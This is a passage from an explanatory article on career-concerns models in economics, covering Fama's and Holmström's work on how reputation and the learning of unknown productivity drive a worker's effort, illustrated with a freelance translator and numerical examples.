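# Career concerns: how reputation shapes effort when several clients assess a worker of unknown productivity

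## What are career concerns, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Career concerns give a worker a reason to work hard today, because today's results will affect what clients pay later. Economists use the term when nobody knows how productive the worker is, clients learn about it from finished work, and they pay more to someone they believe to be more productive. The idea dates from around 1980, in studies of company managers, and economists have since applied it to security analysts, fund managers and politicians seeking re-election.

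Take a freelance translator who has just entered the trade. An editor agrees a fee, sends a novel, and some months later receives a translation. The editor can judge the translation but not the hours or the care behind it. Some of its quality is luck: the novel happened to suit the translator, or the author happened to answer queries promptly. Some of it reflects a lasting knack for the work, which a beginner cannot yet gauge any better than the editor can. In symbols,

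y = θ + a + ε,

where y is the output that the editor sees, θ is the translator's productivity, a is effort, and ε is noise, meaning luck that averages out to zero. The editor observes the sum and none of its parts.

Effort has a private cost c(a), which rises increasingly fast as the translator works harder. The translator bears all of that cost, while the editor gets the better book, so under a fixed fee the translator gains by putting in less effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) describes this problem, called moral hazard, as the danger that a person whose actions are hidden will do what is better for themselves but worse for the parties together. Watching the translator would not necessarily solve it, because the editor might still be unable to describe the right effort in advance or prove to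 a court that it was missing.

In this set-up, one more unit of effort adds one unit of output, whatever the translator's productivity, so the efficient level of effort is where its marginal cost, c′(a), equals 1. If the cost of effort is a²/2, for instance, the marginal cost is a, and efficient effort is 1. That effort adds one unit of output at a cost of one half, leaving a net gain of one half for the two parties to divide.

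### The contractual remedy and its price

The obvious remedy is an explicit incentive, such as paying the translator a fixed sum plus a share k of output. The translator then works until the marginal cost of effort equals k, so effort is efficient when k is 1. The fixed sum can be negative. With a share of 1, the translator then in effect buys the job and keeps everything it earns, much as a franchisee does. This solves the problem completely for a translator who can afford the price and does not mind risk.

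Most people dislike risk, and a worker paid a share of output bears some of the luck that affects it. If the noise in output has variance σε² and the worker receives a share k, the variance of pay is k²σε². This risk is usually accounted for by deducting ½rk²σε² from the worker's welfare, where r measures dislike of risk. Acemoglu (2024), in the MIT lecture slides *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, derives the best share for a worker with quadratic effort costs, which is 1/(1 + rσε²) when effort a costs a²/2.

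Set r and σε² both to 1, and assume that everyone knows θ. Giving the translator a full share of output produces efficient effort and a net gain of 0.5, but the translator's risk cost is also 0.5, so nothing is left. A fixed fee carries no risk but produces no effort. The best contract gives the translator a share of k = ½, which produces half the efficient effort. Output net of effort cost is then 0.375, and subtracting a risk cost of 0.125 leaves the parties 0.25, half of what they could have had if effort were visible. The best share is lower still if output is noisier or the worker is more risk-averse.

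An editor can filter out some of the luck, for example by comparing the translation with other translations of the same author, but some always remains. Explicit incentives can still be useful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts a well-known case at a company installing car windows, where output is easy to count. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent after the company replaced fixed wages with piece rates. About half of the rise came from workers responding to the new pay, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. Acemoglu observes, however, that performance contracts are largely absent in many professions, and lists career concerns among the possible explanations. People in such professions often seem to work hard anyway.

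### Fama's claim

In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Eugene Fama (1980) tried to explain why large corporations survive when the people who run them do not own them. He thought that the labour market could motivate managers, which contracts do badly. Shareholders spread their money across many firms so that no single firm matters much to them, which leaves them little reason to supervise any one manager. But other employers watch how a manager's firm performs, because its performance is evidence of the manager's talent. Fama compares the manager to the coach of a team, whose current wage may not change after a bad season but whose next wage will.

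Fama called the result "full ex post settling up", meaning that the manager loses in later wages everything that slacking costs the firm now. He gave three conditions that together suffice for it. First, the manager's talents and taste for slacking must be uncertain and liable to change, so that employers have to keep inferring them from performance. Second, employers must use that evidence rationally. Third, the effect on later wages must be large enough to outweigh the temptation to slack. Fama admitted that the third condition, stated so generally, "amounts to assuming the desired result", and he gave examples to make it more concrete.

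Fama assumes that a manager's expected product drifts randomly from year to year, and that measured product equals expected product plus noise. Employers set each wage equal to the product they expect, given the record so far. Their best forecast is then a weighted average of past products, with weights that shrink geometrically for older years and add up to 1. Suppose each weight is half the one before it, and slacking lowers this year's measured product by 8. Next year's wage falls by 4, the following one by 2, then by 1, and so on, for a total loss of 8. Because Fama also assumes an interest rate of zero, losing this amount over time is as bad as losing it at once, so the manager gains nothing by slacking.

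The wage losses add up to 8 only if the career goes on long enough. As Fama pointed out, a manager about to retire avoids most of them. Noisier measurement spreads the losses over more years, so more of them would fall after retirement. Fama also saw that the pressure can be too strong. He remarked that young economists can easily imagine an article whose quality matters more to their own market value than to the publisher's profit. He left it as an empirical question how fully wage changes make managers bear the consequences of their performance.

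Fama's paper does not model the worker's choice of effort. His arithmetic shows that later wages absorb the whole of a shortfall, but he never weighs that loss against the disutility of effort to work out what the manager does. Holmström modelled this choice in a paper of April 1982, written for a Festschrift that never appeared. The *Review of Economic Studies* printed it seventeen years later with only minor technical corrections. In that version, *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) calls Fama's idea "rather provocative but interesting" and finds it correct under narrow assumptions but wrong in general.

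### What the model assumes

The central assumption is that neither the worker nor the clients know the worker's talent, θ. They start with the same belief about it, a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance σθ². *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) describes talent as "unknown to everybody". The worker's incentive to exert effort depends on this uncertainty. If everyone already knew θ, editors would learn nothing from a good translation about the next one, and a translator who had already been paid would have no reason to try.

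Clients pay in advance, and they pay the worker's expected output, which is the worker's reputation plus the effort they expect. Everyone in the trade can see output, but nobody can describe it well enough beforehand to write it into a contract. Translation fits this description fairly well, because editors recognise a fine translation when they read one but would struggle to define it for a judge.

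Clients also compete, so an editor who offers a translator less than the expected value of the work loses the translator to another editor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that this competition makes the reward for good work credible. An employer who promises to pay well next year for good work this year may break the promise, but here no promise is needed because a rival will pay for the translator's improved reputation out of self-interest.

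The basic model also makes the worker indifferent to risk, which is odd at first sight, because such a worker could simply take the franchise contract and supply efficient effort. So the assumption that no contract can refer to output is carrying much of the weight. Holmstrom concedes the related point that reputation gives a worker no protection at all against risk, and expects contracts to keep an important role. (How the two combine is the subject of a later section.)

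The translator and editors can keep sharing the same belief about θ even though only the translator knows how hard the work was. Editors know how burdensome effort is and what a better reputation is worth to the translator, so they can work out how much effort to expect. If their expectation is right, both sides subtract the same amount for effort from output and reach the same belief about θ. A translator who knew θ from the start would have something to signal, which would complicate the analysis, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences most of the conclusions would still hold. The shared belief is harder to maintain over a long career when effort and productivity do not simply add together in output, because, as Dewatripont and colleagues note, workers then learn privately how much their own effort achieves.

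### How one output changes a reputation

Suppose editors expect effort a*. When they see output y, they subtract a*, which leaves z = θ + ε, a noisy reading of productivity. They now have two estimates of θ: the old reputation m, with variance σθ², and the new reading z, with variance σε².

With normal distributions the revised belief is again normal, so its mean lies at its peak, which is the value of θ that makes

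(θ − m)²/σθ² + (z − θ)²/σε²

as small as possible. Each term penalises distance from one of the estimates, and the penalty is heavier for the more precise one. Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − m)/σθ² = (z − θ)/σε², and solving for θ gives the new reputation:

new reputation = m + w(y − a* − m), with w = σθ²/(σθ² + σε²).

The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between actual and expected output. The fraction w is the weight on output, or how much reputation rises when output is one unit higher. It is also the share of the variance in surprises that comes from productivity rather than luck.

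Let both variances be 1, so that w = ½. Editors think the translator's productivity is 10 and expect effort of 1, so they expect output of 11. Actual output is 13, which is 2 units more than they expected. They attribute half of this surprise to productivity and half to luck, so the translator's reputation rises by 1, to 11. If the noise variance were three times as large, the weight would be ¼ and the reputation would rise by only half a unit. With almost no noise, editors would attribute nearly all of the surprise to productivity.

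The evidence also makes editors more certain of their view. In the example, the variance of their belief falls from 1 to ½, and it would have fallen just as much after a bad translation.

In the formula, two extra units of output raise reputation by 1 whether they come from working late, talent or good fortune, because editors cannot tell these apart. A worker can therefore raise their reputation by working harder. We need a separate derivation to find how much harder they work when editors anticipate this incentive and allow for it.

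### Signalling and committed types

Career concerns are easy to confuse with other theories in which people make sacrifices to influence what others believe about them. The best known of these is job-market signalling, introduced in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In that model, workers know their own ability but employers do not. Education doesn't raise productivity, but able workers find it easier to get, so they can use it to distinguish themselves. Employers observe education directly and infer ability from it.

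A worker with career concerns has no private knowledge of their own talent. Holmstrom distinguishes this case from signaling because clients observe the worker's action only through noise, and the worker therefore needs no private information except about the action itself. He takes the name "signal jamming" from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. The name fits because a translator who works late is interfering with clients' measurement of a talent that the translator does not know either.

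Other models base reputation on the possibility that some players are committed to one way of behaving. For example, some sellers might always ship sound goods, even when they could gain by cheating. A seller who knows they are not committed imitates those who are for as long as the business of trusting buyers is worth more than the gain from cheating them. Reputation in these models is the probability, in buyers' eyes, that the seller is committed, and if buyers can see quality clearly, one bad delivery destroys it. The translator's reputation is instead an estimate of productivity. A poor translation lowers it by w times the shortfall, and later work can raise it again.

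## Why does a worker try harder when productivity is unknown?

Reputation can matter only if the translator will work again, so the shortest useful model has two periods, today and tomorrow. Today an editor agrees a fee p₁ with the translator and pays it in advance. The translator then chooses effort a₁ and delivers a book of quality y₁ = θ + a₁ + ε₁, which every editor sees. Tomorrow the editors compete for the translator again, and the new fee p₂ can depend on y₁. The translator chooses effort a₂, delivers a second book with its own luck ε₂, and retires.

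The translator does not mind risk, and so maximises the expected value of

p₁ − c(a₁) + δ[p₂ − c(a₂)],

where the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of pay tomorrow. The first sliver of effort costs almost nothing, so c′(0) = 0, and each further unit costs more than the last. Holmstrom assumed only that the cost was increasing and convex. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, added the smoothness and the condition at zero, which together ensure that setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost gives the right answer.

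### Working backwards from the last book

By the time the translator starts the second book, the editor has paid p₂, and no later fee depends on the result. Effort would burden the translator without any reward, so a₂ = 0. Editors foresee this, so for the second book they pay only for expected productivity.

Zero effort here means the effort a worker makes with no incentive, which may be more than nothing. Heinsalu notes that if the worker doesn't mind the first k units of effort, perhaps because the work is pleasant up to a point, effort falls towards k as the incentive fades.

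Now take the first book. Suppose editors expect effort a*. They subtract it from output and revise the translator's reputation as in the previous section, so tomorrow's fee is

p₂ = m + w(y₁ − a* − m),

where w is the weight on output.

The translator knows no more about θ than the editors do, and therefore expects a productivity of m and average luck. Choosing effort a gives an expected output of m + a. Putting this into the formula for the fee, the two m's inside the bracket cancel:

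expected p₂ = m + w(a − a*).

One more unit of effort today raises tomorrow's expected fee by w, which is worth δw today. The translator keeps adding effort until its marginal cost reaches that value. Editors can work this out too, so in equilibrium the effort they expect is the effort they get:

c′(a*) = δw = δσθ²/(σθ² + σε²).

The effort that editors expect moves the whole fee schedule up or down without changing its slope, so the translator's best effort is the same whatever they expect. We can therefore solve for effort first, whereas finding an equilibrium usually means solving for behaviour and expectations together because each depends on the other. As Acemoglu points out, it then remains only to set the editors' expectation equal to that effort. Their expectation also fixes today's fee, p₁ = m + a*.

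Suppose the cost of effort is a²/2, δ = 1, both variances are 1, and the translator's initial reputation is 10. The weight on output is then ½ and the marginal cost of effort is a, so a* = 0.5. Editors pay 10.5 today and, on average, 10 tomorrow. The table compares this effort with two alternatives, assuming editors still expect 0.5.

| Effort today | Expected fee tomorrow | Cost of effort | Fee less cost |
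|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75 | 0 | 9.75 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 9.875 |
| 1 | 10.25 | 0.5 | 9.75 |

Reputation leads the translator to exert effort of 0.5, half the efficient level of 1. Acemoglu attributes the gap to two "leakages". The reward arrives a period late, which reduces its value if δ is below 1. The translator also gets credit for only a fraction w of any extra output, because editors attribute the rest to luck. If δ were 0.8 in the example, effort would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

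### The rat race

The translator works to look more productive, but on average doesn't succeed. Expected reputation tomorrow is 10, the same as today, because editors already subtract the half unit of effort they expect. They would subtract it even if the translator made no effort, so skipping the effort would lower the translator's expected reputation.

Suppose the translator puts in no effort. Output is then 10 on average. Editors still subtract the 0.5 they attribute to effort, which leaves a reading of 9.5, and they revise the translator's reputation to 9.75 because they mistake the lack of effort for a lack of ability. The translator knows that the correct reading was 10, but saying so would not help, since anyone who worked normally and produced a weak book would have the same reason to claim they had slacked.

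Promising in advance to take an easy year doesn't help the translator either. If editors believed the promise, they would subtract nothing from output for effort. The translator could then put in half a unit of effort, raising tomorrow's expected fee by 0.25 at a cost of 0.125. Editors can see that the translator would gain by breaking the promise, so they don't believe it. Holmstrom compared the situation to a rat race, in which everyone has to run to stay in the same place.

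Whether the race leaves the worker worse off depends on who gets the extra output. Competing editors pay for the effort they expect, so today's fee includes 0.5 for effort that costs the translator 0.125. The translator is therefore 0.375 better off than if they could commit to slacking. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026), by contrast, an organisation hires workers on fixed wages and keeps whatever they produce in the first period. The workers' expected later wages are the same however the organisation reports on their performance. Extra effort therefore only makes them worse off, and they prefer the kind of report that gives them less reason to work.

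### When clients already know the worker's productivity

If everyone knows that θ is 10, then σθ² is zero, so the weight on output is zero and effort is zero in both periods. An editor who tried to punish a poor book by offering a fee of 8 for the next one would lose the translator to another editor willing to pay 10. Adding more periods would not create an incentive, because there is none in the last period, so nothing that happens in the period before can affect pay, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

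The incentive depends on clients not knowing the worker's productivity. The results still hold if workers privately know their own productivity, because the reward for one more unit of effort, δw, does not depend on θ. In the example, a brilliant translator and a mediocre one would both supply effort of 0.5, as long as editors could not tell them apart beforehand.

### What strengthens or weakens the incentive

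With quadratic costs and δ = 1, effort equals the weight on output. The next table shows what happens when one variance changes at a time. The gain from effort is a − a²/2, the extra output less its cost. The last column gives the standard deviation of tomorrow's fee, a measure of how far the fee typically is from its average.

| Productivity variance σθ² | Noise variance σε² | Effort | Gain from effort | Standard deviation of tomorrow's fee |
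|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 1.5 |

Efficient effort of 1 would give a gain of 0.5.

A worker tries less hard when the signal is noisier. When the noise variance is 3, editors attribute three quarters of any surprise to luck, including any part due to hard work. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes this in terms of the value of manipulating a signal, which is lower for a noisy signal because it moves beliefs less.

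Greater uncertainty about productivity has the opposite effect. When editors know little about a translator, they attribute more of any surprise in a new book to ability. One would therefore expect a newcomer from an unfamiliar background to work harder than one whose ability editors can judge well from their training. However, the two variances affect effort only through their ratio, so if both were 3, effort would be back at 0.5.

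A more patient worker also tries harder, because tomorrow's fee matters more to them. The level of a worker's reputation doesn't affect effort. A translator whom editors expect to have a productivity of 20 works exactly as hard as one whom they expect to have a productivity of 10, because an extra unit of output raises either translator's fee by w.

People who find effort easier supply more of it. Yildirim uses the cost function a²/(2γ), where a higher γ means effort is easier. With this function, effort here is γδw and efficient effort is γ, so reputation always produces a fraction δw of efficient effort, whether the job is easy or hard.

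Reputation has the same effect on effort as a contract that gives the worker a share δw of output. Noise weakens both incentives. Under the contract, it makes a large share too risky for a worker who dislikes risk. With reputation, it makes clients infer less about productivity from output, which reduces effort even though this translator doesn't mind risk.

The last column of the table shows the uncertainty that a risk-averse worker would have to accept. When a book reveals more about ability, reputations change more after it appears. The conditions that bring effort closest to the efficient level therefore also make the worker's next fee hardest to predict. The basic model assumes that this unpredictability does no harm.

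### Where additivity and normality matter

The model has only one equilibrium, in which the worker exerts the same effort whatever their reputation or past luck. Two assumptions produce this result, each in a different way.

In an additive model, output is the sum of productivity, effort and noise. Editors subtract the effort they expect, and the remainder is equally informative about productivity whether they subtract a lot or a little. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, show that in such a model with normally distributed noise, the market's expectation affects the worker's prospects only through the difference between actual and expected effort. In equilibrium that difference is zero, so the reward for a little more effort is the same whatever level editors expect. Marginal cost rises with effort and can equal this reward at only one level, so there is only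 one equilibrium.

The argument fails without additivity. If effort changed how much a book revealed about ability, the reward would depend on how much effort editors expected. Dewatripont and colleagues warn that there could then be several equilibria, a case that a later section covers.

The weight on output is constant because the distributions are normal. If editors instead thought every translator was either brilliant or hopeless, a slight improvement to a middling book would shift their opinion a good deal, while the same improvement to a superb book would barely change it, because they would already be convinced. The translator would then have to average the reward for effort over all the outputs that might result. That average would still not depend on expected effort, because output is additive, but the simple formula for w would no longer apply.

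A constant weight also ensures that setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost finds the translator's best effort. Without it, the translator might do better at a very different level of effort. Yildirim, who allows for distributions other than the normal, can rule this out only when marginal cost rises steeply enough to outpace any upward curve in expected pay. With normal distributions, expected pay rises linearly with effort and the cost curves upwards, so the translator's payoff has a single peak. Liang uses this shape to prove that the equilibrium is unique.

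Finally, under the normality assumption, luck doesn't affect how hard the translator works on the next book, because a good book and a bad one reduce the editors' uncertainty by the same amount. If translators were all either brilliant or hopeless, a lucky debut could make editors almost certain that the translator was brilliant, leaving little reason to work hard on the next book.

This matters once a translator's career has more than one book left to influence, because the weight editors put on the next book depends on how uncertain they still are. Heinsalu points out that everyone can calculate in advance how this uncertainty will change, and that the effort editors expect does not vary with reputation. Two translators who began with the same prospects and have published the same number of books will therefore work equally hard on the next one, even if luck has left one earning far more.

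## How does effort change over a career of repeated assessment?

A translator with only two books to translate can influence only one later fee. In a longer career, each book affects every fee that follows it, while editors grow surer of the translator's productivity with every book they read. Holmstrom worked out how this affects effort. Suppose the translator completes one book a year and, for now, that the translator's productivity, θ, never changes.

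### How one book affects all later fees

The algebra is simpler with precisions than with variances. A precision is 1 divided by a variance, so higher precision means more certainty. Let h₁ = 1/σθ² be the precision of the editors' initial belief about θ, and hε = 1/σε² the precision of one book as a reading of θ. With normal distributions, precisions of independent evidence add up. By the start of year s, editors have read s − 1 books, so the precision of their belief is

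hₛ = h₁ + (s − 1)hε.

The translator's reputation is then an average of the initial estimate and the s − 1 readings, each weighted by its precision. Each reading has weight hε/hₛ, so if the book of year t is one unit better, the fee in any later year s is higher by that amount.

Heinsalu reaches the same result step by step. An extra unit of output in year t initially raises reputation by hε/(hₜ + hε). Each later book dilutes this gain, because editors revising their opinion in year n give the old one a weight of only hₙ/(hₙ + hε). Multiplying the initial gain by these weights cancels the intermediate terms and leaves hε/hₛ. Since later effort does not depend on reputation, fees do not rise any further.

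If both variances are 1, then hₛ = s. A first book that is one unit better raises the second year's fee by 1/2, the third year's by 1/3, the fourth year's by 1/4, and so on. The effect shrinks as the translator produces more books, but it never reaches zero.

The marginal benefit of effort in year t is the discounted sum of these effects:

c′(aₜ) = δhε/hₜ₊₁ + δ²hε/hₜ₊₂ + δ³hε/hₜ₊₃ + …,

with one term for each fee still to come. The sum begins with next year's fee because the editor has already paid this year's. In a two-year career it has a single term, δhε/(h₁ + hε), which equals the δw of the previous section. The sum printed in Holmstrom's 1999 paper starts with the current year, an error that Heinsalu corrects. The additional term would imply positive effort even in the final year, when the translator has nothing left to gain.

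### A career of five books

Let both precisions be 1, the discount factor 0.9, the cost of effort a²/2 and the initial reputation 10. Effort in the first year is then 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + 0.656/5, or about 1.03.

| Year | Effect of one more unit of output on each later fee | Effort | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 1.03 | 11.03 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.65 | 10.65 |
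| 3 | 1/4, 1/5 | 0.39 | 10.39 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.18 | 10.18 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 10 |

The translator's effort starts slightly above the efficient level of 1 and ends at zero. It can exceed the efficient level because several editors rely on the same evidence. One more unit of output is worth 1 to the editor who receives it, but it raises later fees by 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, a total of 1.28 before discounting. Fama noticed this excess effort among young economists.

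Acemoglu says that in long careers, people generally work too hard when young and not hard enough when old. He suggests comparing assistant professors with tenured faculty. But a long career does not guarantee overwork at the start. If luck has four times the variance of productivity and δ is 0.9, first-year effort is only 0.90, even in a career that never ends.

The average fee also falls from year to year, because reputation stays at 10 on average while editors pay for less and less effort. Bonatti and Hörner (2017), in *Career concerns with exponential learning*, note that expected pay never rises in Holmstrom's model. Pay usually does rise with experience, so something outside the model must raise it in real careers. Camargo, Lange and Pastorino (2022), in *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages*, attribute most of this growth in pay to skills that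 workers acquire on the job.

### Why effort falls even without retirement

Effort declines in the example because editors know more each year, so the next book changes their minds less, and because the translator has fewer fees left to influence. If the translator never retired, only the editors' learning would reduce effort. With the same numbers, effort would then be 1.56 in the first year, 0.90 in the fourth, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.32 in the twentieth. It would keep falling towards zero because editors would eventually know θ almost exactly.

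The approach of retirement therefore reduces effort from 1.56 to 1.03 in the first year. The effect is much larger by the fourth year, when it reduces effort from 0.90 to 0.18.

Bonatti and Hörner point out that if a career has no end, Holmstrom's model has other equilibria, which his analysis leaves aside. For instance, editors might expect different levels of effort after good and bad books, and the resulting differences in fees could themselves motivate the translator. The calculations here follow Holmstrom in assuming that expected effort depends only on the year.

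### When productivity drifts

Effort declines toward zero because editors eventually have nothing left to learn about a translator's productivity. Holmstrom therefore let productivity change over time, since a translator might get better or worse at capturing current speech. Each year productivity, θ, changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance D.

Let V be the variance of the editors' belief just before they read a book. Reading it reduces the variance to Vσε²/(V + σε²), and the year's drift then adds D. After enough years the two effects balance:

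V = Vσε²/(V + σε²) + D.

Write μ for σε²/(V + σε²), the weight that editors keep on the old reputation, so that 1 − μ is the weight on the latest output. Let r now stand for D/σε², the drift variance divided by the noise variance, instead of risk aversion as in the first section. Dividing the balance equation by σε² and replacing V/σε² with (1 − μ)/μ gives

(1 − μ)/μ = (1 − μ) + r, or (1 − μ)² = rμ.

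The solution between 0 and 1 is

μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r).

If this year's book is one unit better, next year's fee rises by 1 − μ. Editors keep a share μ of their old opinion at each revision, so the following fee is higher by μ(1 − μ), the one after that by μ²(1 − μ), and so on. Discounting and adding these gains gives steady-state effort, the level at which effort settles:

c′(a*) = δ(1 − μ)(1 + δμ + δ²μ² + …) = δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ).

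Heinsalu confirms this formula but finds an extra factor of μ in the more general condition just before it in the 1999 paper.

The table shows steady-state effort for three rates of drift. The third column gives the average time before the translator receives the reward for a better book.

| Drift ratio r | Weight on latest output | Average wait in years | Effort, δ = 0.9 | Effort, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
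| 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.5 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The translator now keeps working hard indefinitely. When productivity drifts faster, old books are less informative about its current level, so editors give recent books more weight and effort moves closer to the efficient level. The total reward before discounting is the same in every row, but it arrives sooner with faster drift, so an impatient translator values it more. Less noise in output has the same effect.

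### Reaching the steady state

Editors may know much less or much more about a newcomer than about a typical translator in the steady state. When r = 0.1 and the noise variance is 1, the variance of their belief settles at 0.37. The next table compares two newcomers whose initial variance is 1 with a well-known entrant whose initial variance is 0.1, perhaps because a demanding training programme publishes its marks. All three careers are endless, and δ is 0.9.

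| Year | Newcomer, fixed productivity | Newcomer, drifting productivity | Well-known entrant, drifting productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Holmstrom proved that effort always moves towards the steady state without overshooting it. Effort falls towards that level if editors start out less certain than they will be in the steady state, and rises towards it if they start out more certain. He considered the first case the usual one, since clients normally know least about people who have just started. Heinsalu repaired a faulty step in the proof without changing the result.

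A new translator whose productivity drifts exerts less effort than one whose productivity is fixed (1.14 compared with 1.56), because their debut soon becomes outdated evidence of their productivity. From the sixth year onwards, the translator whose productivity drifts works harder.

Camargo and colleagues study careers of limited length with drifting productivity, where the incentive for effort depends on both the clients' uncertainty and the years left before retirement. Both decline for an ordinary newcomer, so effort falls throughout. For the well-known entrant, editors' growing uncertainty strengthens the incentive while approaching retirement weakens it. Over a ten-year career, this entrant's effort rises from 0.27 in the first year to 0.58 in the fifth, then falls to 0.24 in the ninth and zero in the tenth. Low effort early in a career is therefore compatible with career concerns if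 clients begin well informed.

### When Fama's claim is true

If δ = 1, the steady-state formula reduces to (1 − μ)/(1 − μ), which is 1 for any amount of drift. The translator then supplies efficient effort without a performance contract, as Fama claimed. In the first section's illustration of that claim, where each year's weight is half the previous year's (r = ½), slacking that costs the firm 8 also costs the manager 8 in later wages. With δ = 0.9, those lost wages are worth only about 6.5 today, so the manager slacks somewhat.

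The claim requires some drift in productivity, even for a patient worker. Without drift, the effects on later fees are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit as the career gets longer. Heinsalu shows that Holmstrom's comparison of effort with and without drift is not well defined at δ = 1. Holmstrom found it striking that the smallest amount of drift seemed to turn zero effort into efficient effort. But with no discounting and no drift, the marginal benefit of effort in an endless career is infinite, so no finite effort satisfies the marginal condition. Even with drift, total pay over an endless undiscounted career is infinite, so the translator's best choice makes sense only if defined by that condition.

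The claim also holds only once effort has reached its steady state. With δ = 1 and r = 0.1, the newcomer's effort is 1.56 in the first year, 1.28 in the second and 1.14 in the third, and gradually settles at 1. A patient newcomer therefore works too hard for some years, and the excess lasts longer when output is noisy relative to drift. A real worker may retire before effort settles.

Camargo and colleagues estimated how quickly clients learn by fitting their model to the pay of 5,364 male managers at one American service firm between 1981 and 1988. In the best fit, the standard deviation is about $49,000 for initial productivity and $523,000 for luck, in 1988 dollars. An employer would then put a weight of less than 1 per cent on a new manager's first year of output. With δ = 0.95, reputation would give the manager a marginal incentive of only about 0.13 in the first year of a 40-year career,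 compared with the efficient level of 1.

Other researchers have estimated much faster learning, so Camargo and colleagues also tried a version in which the weight on output is 0.2 at the start of a career and 0.05 in the long run. That version did not reproduce the fall in the variance of pay late in careers. Even with a long-run weight of 0.05, the marginal incentive would be only 0.49 at δ = 0.95, because the reward takes 20 years to arrive on average. Fama's claim would be a poor approximation for these managers late in their careers under either set of estimates.

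Fama's result also leaves out the harm that risk does to the worker. In the steady state, the surprise in each book has variance V + σε² = σε²/μ. The fee moves by 1 − μ times the surprise, so the variance of its yearly change is (1 − μ)²σε²/μ, which equals D because (1 − μ)² = rμ. The translator bears all the risk of drifting productivity, and these changes in pay do not tend to reverse. If D is 1, the standard deviation of the total change over 25 years is 5, which is large for someone who starts with a fee of about 11. Faster drift strengthens the incentive to work, but it also exposes the translator to more risk.

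Finally, output has to be linear in productivity. Holmstrom considered cases in which output is f(θ) + a and there is no noise, so the whole reward for effort arrives in the next fee. If f(θ) = e^θ and the drift variance is 0.2, random drift raises the expected value of e^θ by about 10.5 per cent a year, because gains in θ add more to output than equal losses subtract. An editor who sees one more unit of output and attributes it to productivity therefore expects 1.105 more units next year. Without discounting, the translator's marginal incentive is also 1.105, and effort is too high. With other shapes of f, effort can be too low.

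Holmstrom thought something similar happens when employers give the most important jobs to the people they think are most productive. Output may be linear in productivity within each job, but a better reputation also gets a worker a job where productivity matters more. Pay then rises more and more steeply with reputation, and people work harder for promotion than their current output justifies.

### Other patterns of learning and effort

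In Holmstrom's model, productivity changes only by chance. *Career Concerns and the Nature of Skills* (Cisternas, 2018) compares this with a model in which workers build their skills through past effort, and skills alone determine output. Effort early in a career can be inefficiently high when workers can't control their skills, as in the five-book example, but workers who build their skills through effort always invest too little in them.

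Falling effort also depends on how clients pay. In Holmstrom's model each client buys one period of work and pays in advance, so effort is easiest to motivate while clients are still uncertain. *Dynamic Incentive Contracts under Parameter Uncertainty* studies long-term contracts for a risk-averse worker and reaches the opposite conclusion. Early results have the greatest influence on beliefs there too, but this makes incentives costlier to provide at the start. The best contract therefore links pay to performance most closely in the early years. (A later section explains why other contracts do the reverse and strengthen the link towards retirement.)

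Bonatti and Hörner consider work in which success is rare, such as drug research. A worker is either talented or not, and only a talented worker can make a breakthrough. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely at each moment. Once one happens, clients know the worker is talented and pay accordingly. Until then, they see only that no breakthrough has come, and they become steadily more pessimistic about the worker's talent.

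The reward for effort is the difference between what a worker would earn after a breakthrough and what they would earn without one. This difference may be small at the start, because clients are still optimistic and pay well. If no breakthrough comes, clients become less optimistic and pay less, so the worker has more to gain from a breakthrough and effort can rise. Later, the worker begins to doubt their own talent and has less time left to benefit from a success, so effort falls, reaching zero at the end of the career. This rise and fall is more likely for workers who start with a high reputation.

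Unlike in Holmstrom's model, effort in one year also weakens the incentive to work in earlier years. If clients expect hard work next year, they will pay more next year even to someone who has not yet succeeded, so the worker gains less from a breakthrough now. Because pay continues despite failure, the worker puts in too little effort in total. They also put it in too late. Someone seeking the greatest net benefit for everyone would do more of the same work earlier, when a breakthrough still seems more likely and there is more time to benefit from it.

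## What changes when several clients assess the same worker?

Most translators work for more than one publisher, but so far we have assumed that each book has one buyer and that the translator produces one book at a time. With several clients, the translator's incentive to work depends on whether they judge the same book or different ones, how the translator divides effort between them, and how many of them will pay again. Extra clients can make the translator work much harder or almost stop working.

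In the examples below, both variances and δ equal 1 and effort costs are quadratic, unless stated otherwise. A translator with one client then supplies effort of ½, as in the two-period model.

### Several judges of one piece of work

Suppose that n editors read the same translation and publish their opinions, as the jury for a prize might. Editor i's opinion is

yᵢ = θ + a + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is that editor's own error, due perhaps to taste or haste. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the market averages the opinions, and the noise variance of the average is σε²/n. Putting this into the formula for the weight on output gives the reward for one more unit of effort:

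σθ²/(σθ² + σε²/n) = nσθ²/(nσθ² + σε²).

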